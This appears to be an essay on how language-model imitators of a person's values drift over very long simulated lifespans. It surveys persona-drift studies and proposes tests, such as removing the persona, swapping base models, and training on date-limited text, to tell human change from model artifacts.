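A long conversation between two copies of one model may become very strange. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. But the state a conversation settles into isn't always extreme. In debates without assigned sides, each model's opinion on the topic settled at its own level.

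Both debaters could see the whole conversation and not only the last reply, so the iterated learning result doesn't quite apply. It therefore doesn't show that a model's attractor is its prior, gradually uncovered by the conversation.

### A society that hardly drifted

Atif and colleagues found much less drift. They gave 1,238 simulated people the backgrounds and values of real participants in the World Values Survey. The values lay on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with security and survival to concern with self-expression. The simulated people talked in pairs about subjects such as the retirement age, and each took part in about six conversations of roughly ten turns. Another language model judged what values they expressed.

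| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

These figures follow the stricter of two scoring rules. Under the more lenient one, between 0.8% and 2.4% drifted.

The right-hand column is less reassuring when read with the column beside it, because more than half of the simulated people never expressed the values they were supposed to have. The survey data put 10.3% of them in the group with both traditional and survival values, but by the end this group had grown to between 18.4% and 39.2%, depending on the model. The share with moderate values on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%. Since few of the simulated people changed after the first two conversations, most of this shift must have happened at the start. A persona that starts with the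 values the model would have moved it toward anyway is unlikely to drift much.

Biographical detail seems to be partly responsible. For 82 of the simulated people, the researchers removed age, country, religion and other biographical details, leaving only the assigned values. GPT-4o then portrayed 71% of them faithfully. Perhaps its earlier portrayals had been based on stereotypes of, say, elderly farmers rather than on the description of the particular farmer. Adding more facts about the woman might therefore make an imitator less like her, if those facts invite stereotypes.

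The measure could also have missed some drift, because it compares a person's first two conversations with the complete history, which includes those two. For someone with six conversations, the first two make up a third of the history, so a change of mind in the last conversation might not show.

None of the studies of drift measured quite the same thing.

| Study | Longest run | What counted as drift |
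|---|---|---|
| *The Assistant Axis* | 15 turns | Internal signals move away from the default character |
| Leins and colleagues | 28 turns | Symptoms differ from those at the start |
| Ding and colleagues | 9,643 agent steps | Answers sound less like an assistant than after filler text |
| Atif and colleagues | About six conversations on average | Values differ from those in the first two conversations |

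Only the last of these is about values. A model could start saying it likes Python without changing what it would do for a stranger, so a large effect in the third row is consistent with a small one in the fourth.

Most of the runs are also very short compared with a life. Six conversations are perhaps an ordinary day for a sociable person, and an experiment covering one simulated day can't distinguish between two possibilities. If 1.9% of simulated people drifted each day at a constant rate, 99.9% would have drifted within a year. If nearly all drift happens in the first few exchanges, as Ding and colleagues found for a different measure, hardly any more would drift in 260 years.

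### Training an imitator not to drift

Developers can train models not to drift, at least over short periods. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) worked with models that play patients, students and conversation partners. Such models are often too easily influenced: a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words from a therapist, and a simulated student will adopt whatever way of learning suits the teacher.

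The researchers had another language model check each remark $r_t$ against the original persona description $P$. With $J = 1$ for a consistent remark and $J = 0$ for an inconsistent one, the score for a conversation of $T$ remarks is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t).$$

They used this as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training raised a small Llama model's score by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% when it played a patient and 20.6% when it played a student. The improvement persisted in 60-turn conversations, the longest they tested.

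This reward suits an hour-long conversation, since nobody recovers from depression in an hour. But most people with depression do feel better at some point in the following years, and the same reward would count every happier remark as an error. The paper describes its own idea of identity as narrow and static, and acknowledges that the method may penalise justified changes.

Over 260 years the penalty would be severe. Suppose the woman would have given up her view about promises to the dead at the age of 100. An imitator that does the same is consistent with its original description for only 60 of the 260 years, so it scores 0.23 on this subject, while one that never reconsiders scores 1. Another of the paper's measures gives a remark 0 if it contradicts any earlier one, so a woman who changes her mind once would score 0 every time she states her new opinion for the rest of her life, however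 consistently she holds it.

Other ways of preventing drift have the same limitation. The monitor that Leins and colleagues used treats the start of the conversation as the correct standard. *The Assistant Axis* describes a method that stops a model's internal signals from moving too far from the default character. The method cut harmful replies to certain manipulative prompts by almost 60% without making the models less capable, but it would keep the woman's imitator close to a helpful chatbot. A developer could look for a similar direction for the woman herself, but would have to find it in a model of her at forty.

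A developer could also reward consistency less strongly, so that the imitator resists a flattering neighbour but can still change its mind after a century of experience. But to decide how strongly to reward consistency, the developer would need to know roughly how much the imitated person would have changed.

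## Tests that separate human change from artifacts

A developer trains an imitator on a man's record up to age forty. At forty, the imitator gives blood, stops for stranded drivers and sends a tenth of its salary to charities abroad. At a subjective age of 180 it does none of these things, though it is as warm as ever towards family and friends. No experiment can compare it with the man at that age, but several can provide evidence on whether the change has a human cause or is an artifact.

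### Taking the persona away

The loss of concern might come from the model that plays the man. To check this, the developer can remove the man at a point where he faces a choice and see what the model does without him. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with fictional characters.

The researchers took 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts and stopped each one past the middle. From the text up to that point, a language model wrote a card for each main character, covering traits, values, relationships and memories. An actor model then played all the main characters while other models ran the world around them. The story continued until its central tension was settled or nothing more was happening. They repeated this with six actor models and kept the author's continuation for comparison.

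At each of 3,846 decision points, the actor model chose again without the card but with the character's name, location, factual memories and everything that had happened so far. A judge model rated each action on a five-step scale: giving way, holding back, pressing, openly opposing, and crossing a line by means such as force, threat or theft. It also judged which steps suited the character, using the card and a description of the situation but without seeing the character's actual choice.

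Zhang and colleagues analysed the 2,824 decisions of characters who had shown in interviews that they still knew who they were. In about three quarters of these decisions, the model chose a step that suited the character even without the card. The card changed an unsuitable step to a suitable one in only 7% to 18% of decisions, depending on the model. Unsuitable choices made without the card were more often too cautious than too forceful. Across characters, interview scores for how well the model played the role correlated only weakly with the card's effect on decisions (−0.22 to 0.09).

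The developer could ask the imitator at 180 whether it would stop for a stranded driver, once with the man's record and once without. If it says both times that it would drive past, that is weak evidence of an artifact, because the two answers would often match anyway. If the answers matched steadily more often between forty and 180, the evidence would be stronger, since this would suggest that the model's default answers were replacing the man's.

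The history can skew the results of this test. When a card called for crossing a line, the models did so 80% of the time with the card and 66% of the time without it. A cautious assistant would be unlikely to do that unprompted, so the history, which the model had written while it had the card, probably still showed what the character was like. By 180, the man's history contains decades of driving past people, and any model might continue the pattern. A fairer test would start a second run at forty without his record and put it through the same events. Zhang and colleagues ran whole stories without cards, but with only one of the six models.

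If the developer trained the model to imitate the man instead of describing him on a card, there is no card to remove. The developer would have to go back to the general model from before that training, which has its own default character. That model has also learned from many people, so it might drive past because nearly everyone would after 140 more years.

### Changing the model

The developer can also train imitators of the same man from different base models and run each one many times in the same simulated world. If their drift differs, the models are responsible for at least some of it. Let $p$ be the man's probabilities at 180 and $q_1$ and $q_2$ those of two imitators, and let $d$ be the total variation distance. Then

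$$d(q_1, q_2) \le d(q_1, p) + d(p, q_2).$$

Suppose the first imitator loses its concern for strangers in 90% of runs and the second in 20%. The distance between them is at least 0.7, so at least one of them is 0.35 or more away from the man, whatever he would have done. We can conclude this without data on people aged 180, but we can't tell which imitator is wrong, and the same software must play the neighbours in both cases.

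Agreement between imitators doesn't guarantee that they resemble the man, since two identical imitators can be equally far from him. They may also agree because they share a bias. Zhang and colleagues had a judge score the replays and the originals for mood, eventfulness, progress towards settling the central tension, and warmth between characters. For all six models, the replays averaged lower than the originals on all four scores. In one original script, a secretary accepts a deal that would save her cousin, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses. Of the 40 originals, 39 resolve their central tension, while only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved.

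Some of this gap may arise because fiction writers have to finish their stories, whereas real people can leave a quarrel unsettled for thirty years. Each story also had only one human continuation for comparison, and the researchers never changed the models that ran the world. Even so, a shared tendency to hold back and let relationships cool could, over 140 years, look much like a man losing his concern for strangers. Other shared errors are easier to confirm. Every model that Wang and colleagues tested got the direction of retirement's effect on conscientiousness wrong.

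A related test uses the same model to imitate different people. The original stories in *ANIMASK* diverged in mood as they went on, and the standard deviation of their scores rose from 0.94 to 2.11. In the replays it ended between 0.72 and 1.11, so their final moods were more alike. If imitations of forty very different people all stop caring about strangers at around age 150, whatever has happened to them, the model is a likelier cause than their experiences. But a tendency that all humans share would produce the same result.

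### Changing one thing at a time

The developer can also keep the man, the model and the history fixed, and change a single input.

| Change | Result that points to an artifact | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The diary gives his age as 80, not 180 | Concern for strangers returns | A man who thinks he is 80 may expect to die soon, which could change a real person too |
| Different software summarises his past | Concern depends on the software | Both programs may leave out the same things |
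| A new random seed | Runs with the same major events end further apart than real lives would | Nobody knows how far apart real lives would be by 180 |
| Trivial events, such as buying a kettle | He changes as much as after serious events | A small effect can be hard to see in a few runs |

A test can also vary the history itself. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) gave language models accounts of good or bad past conduct, then asked them to make the same decision. A good past made the moral choice more likely than a bad one did, by 15.4 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B but only 0.1 points in a small OLMo model. If the man's imitator responded as little as OLMo did, his experiences could explain little of the change. If it responded as strongly as Gemma, one selfish decade might lead to more. A real man's past also affects his choices, so the developer would want to measure this effect in people before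 calling the imitator's response an artifact.

The developer could also give the simulated man the events of somebody else's life. Wang and colleagues, testing their LifeMem system, gave simulated survey respondents random events as a control. The table shows how far the agents' pattern of changed answers was from the human pattern.

| Events given to the agent | Llama 8B | Ministral 8B | Qwen 9B |
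|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved from the person's own life | 0.365 | 0.469 | 0.339 |
| Random | 0.380 | 0.392 | 0.347 |

The person's own events gave only a slightly better match than random events with two of the models, and a worse match with Ministral. The complete LifeMem system beat the random-event control with all three models, but it also updated the agents' weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the events. If the man's imitator stops showing concern for strangers no matter whose life history it is given, his own experiences are probably not the cause.

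Trivial events are a kind of placebo, and the developer should add many of them at once. Suppose the imitator would normally help a stranger half the time, and each trivial event lowers that probability by 0.1 percentage points. Detecting the effect of one event at twice its standard error would take about two million runs with the event and two million without it. If the effects add up, 200 such events lower the probability by 20 points, and fifty runs with them and fifty without are enough.

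Another test is to reword the event and see whether the result changes. In the study of life events, the average shifts kept their direction after rewording in 80% to 93% of cases. This makes it less likely that the shifts are noise, but an imitator can make the same mistake under every wording.

### Hiding the later years

These tests can expose an artifact without showing what a real person would do. To learn that, the developer could train an imitator on people's lives up to sixty, run it to ninety, and compare it with the same people from sixty to ninety. Plotting the error against years past sixty would show how quickly the imitation gets worse. If the imitator's concern for strangers falls after sixty while the real people's stays steady, the fall is an artifact.

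This test has two versions. The easier one hides only the later years of the people being imitated, so the model can still learn about old age from everyone else. It can't do that for age 180, which nobody has reached. The harder version removes everything said or written by people over sixty. This still leaves descriptions of old people by their children, and no such descriptions exist for anyone aged 180.

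The evaluators also have to decide whether to tell the imitator about real events, such as each bereavement and house move, as they happened. If they do, they test only its responses to a given history. Letting it live its own simulated life also tests whether it gets into the situations a real person would, and is closer to what happens in a run to age 180.

The survey behind LifeMem already covers enough years to cut off the data at age sixty and compare the imitation with people's actual responses up to their mid-seventies. People who drop out or die would be missing from the later years, so the remaining respondents might look steadier than the whole group would have been.

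Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, suggest a version for a single person, in which researchers train a model on that person's writings up to a certain date and test it on the later ones. Bertrand Russell would be a good subject because he was 58 at the end of 1930 and kept writing until he was 97. Modern language models have been trained on his later work, so the researchers would have to start from a model trained on nothing written after 1930. But Russell's life could have gone differently, so a mismatch between the model's output and his later writings would prove little without tests on many more people like him.

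Even a good error curve ends at the last recorded age. Suppose the error is 0.01 at 61 and rises steadily to 0.3 at 90. If it keeps rising at that rate, it reaches its maximum of 1 at 160, and the imitator is useless at 180. If it levels off after 90, the imitator might still be worth consulting. The data fit both possibilities, so the developer would have to extrapolate the error as well as the man's behavior.

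### Models that stop at a date

We can similarly hide the future from a model by training it only on text from before a certain date. We can then ask it about later moral views and compare its answers with what people came to think.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, used language models to represent each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Its PG-Predict task shows an algorithm these models' preferences in chronological order and rewards it for being close to the values of later centuries. The table gives the best score for three approaches under two standard ways of training on preferences. Higher scores are better.

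| Approach | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest century | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| First-order extrapolation | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 29.5 | 30.1 |

First-order extrapolation, the simplest kind, never ranked first. But following the latest century was the best approach under one training method and the worst under the other, so the scores may depend more on the training than on how morals change. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and say their models reflect historical trends only to a limited degree. They also made the models by further training Llama 3, whose original training data included plenty of modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model had been exposed to later morals.

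Newer models avoid this by learning from old text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on nothing published after 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one, along with a test of 2,344 historical events written partly to check that the training text contained no later knowledge. Such checks are necessary. Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1930 is no substitute for training on old text, because it doesn't reliably work.

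Models trained only on old text reproduce the values of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that models trained only on Polish text from before 1918 reproduce the antisemitism of the time. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model trained on Classical Chinese similarly reproduces period views on gender, ethnicity and hierarchy. When Yakura and colleagues gave talkie sentences to complete, its completions described spanking a misbehaving child as justifiable. But reproducing a period's outlook doesn't show that a model can predict how that outlook will change. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. An imitator might likewise portray a man of 180 as a man of ninety with the same traits exaggerated.

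Talkie's developers also measured the model's surprise at short descriptions of historical events. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes their explanation that surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A similar plateau in a hidden-age test would not necessarily be encouraging, because it could mean that the model was already guessing, and guesses don't get worse with distance.

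A model trained on old text may get later morals wrong for reasons other than its cutoff, such as being smaller than a modern model or having learned from badly scanned pages. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a date-limited one only in its cutoff. The talkie release does include a model with the same architecture and training budget trained on the modern web, which makes for a fairer comparison.

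Asking a 1930 model about 1990 is also rather like stating an age in a prompt. To make the test more like an accumulated run, researchers could give talkie the news year by year and see whether its answers follow the opinion polls. From 1936 onwards, for example, pollsters asked whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her.

Even then, the analogy between a society and a man would fail in an important way, because public opinion changes partly when people die and younger people with different views replace them. A man of 180 would have outlived his whole generation, so a model could predict public opinion in 1990 very well and still be wrong about how someone born in 1890 would have changed by then. The people answering polls in 1990 were also of ordinary ages, so predicting their answers doesn't require knowing how a second century of life changes a person.

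Yakura and colleagues also describe an experiment that resembles the man's case more closely. Starting from one 1930 model, researchers would continue training two copies towards 1950, one on real text and the other on an invented record without the Second World War. They could compare only the first copy with history, because the second, like every imitated life that continues past the human record, would have nothing real to be compared with.

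### Weighing the results for the man of 180

Suppose the developer starts with even odds that the man's loss of concern is a human tendency rather than an artifact. The table shows how each test result might change those odds. The numbers are invented, but they reflect how likely each result is under each explanation.

| Test | Result favouring a human cause | Odds multiplied by | Result favouring an artifact | Odds multiplied by |
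|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the man's record | The model stops for strangers | 2.5 | It drives past too | 0.83 |
| Use other base models | They also lose concern | 1.6 | They keep it | 0.4 |
| Replace the memory software | Concern stays lost | 1.5 | It returns | 0.25 |
| Give him a life of trivial events | Concern survives | 2 | He loses it anyway | 0.33 |
| Hide ages 60 to 90 | The imitator predicts real people's concern | 1.75 | It doesn't | 0.5 |

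The first number, 2.5, is the ratio of two assumed probabilities that the model without the man's record would still stop for strangers: 0.25 if the cause is human and 0.1 if it is an artifact. If the model drives past, the factor is 0.75/0.9, or 0.83, which is close to 1 because the model's default so often matches the persona anyway.

If all five results favour a human cause, the odds rise to 21 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If all five favour an artifact, the probability falls to about 1.4%. Both figures are too extreme, because multiplying the odds assumes the tests are independent. For example, all the imitators may have learned from much the same text, so one misleading pattern in it could affect several tests.

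Another problem with the 95% is that the developer may have missed an artifact that would produce the same results as a human cause in every test. For instance, an imitator and every other model trained on similar data could have learned exactly how people change up to age 122 and then extended the pattern wrongly. Comparisons with real people couldn't reveal this error, because it appears only past the oldest recorded age. Suppose the developer initially gives such a hidden artifact a 10% chance, an ordinary artifact 40% and a human cause 50%. Five favourable results reduce the ordinary artifact's share to almost nothing, but the odds of a human cause over the hidden artifact stay at five to one. The probability of a human cause is then 81%, and no number of further tests of this kind could raise it above 83%.

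### Evidence about how the change happens

One reply is that the developer should look for the mechanism behind the change. The developer could first delete different kinds of event from the imitator's history and rerun the imitation to find out what his loss of concern depends on. If it depends on how many strangers in trouble he has met, and hardly at all on his age, the developer could then look for people who have met a great many such strangers.

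If the man meets one such stranger a month, he will meet 1,680 between the ages of 40 and 180. A nurse in an emergency department who sees ten patients a day for 200 days a year passes that number within a year. Thousands of people have therefore had as much of the experience that supposedly changed him. If nurses lose their concern at the rate the imitator does, a human cause becomes more likely, and if they keep it for thirty years, a human cause becomes much less likely. Knowing the mechanism would let the developer test part of a very long life against people with ordinary lifespans.

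This seems to be the most promising kind of evidence, because it could reduce the chance of the hidden artifact that the other tests can't address. But a nurse, unlike a man of 180, meets the strangers close together, has colleagues to talk to, and chose the job, perhaps because suffering doesn't wear her down easily. The man has years between bad encounters in which to recover or brood.

The developer would also have to assume that effects too small to notice in an ordinary life stay unimportant later. Suppose the slow filling of memory lowers people's concern for strangers by 1% by the age of eighty, and the effect doubles every twenty years. A survey of eighty-year-olds would probably miss it. By 120 the drop would be 4%, which nobody could measure in the one or two people who have lived that long, and by 180 it would be 32%. The nurses wouldn't show it either, because their memories are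 no older than anyone else's, however many strangers they have met.
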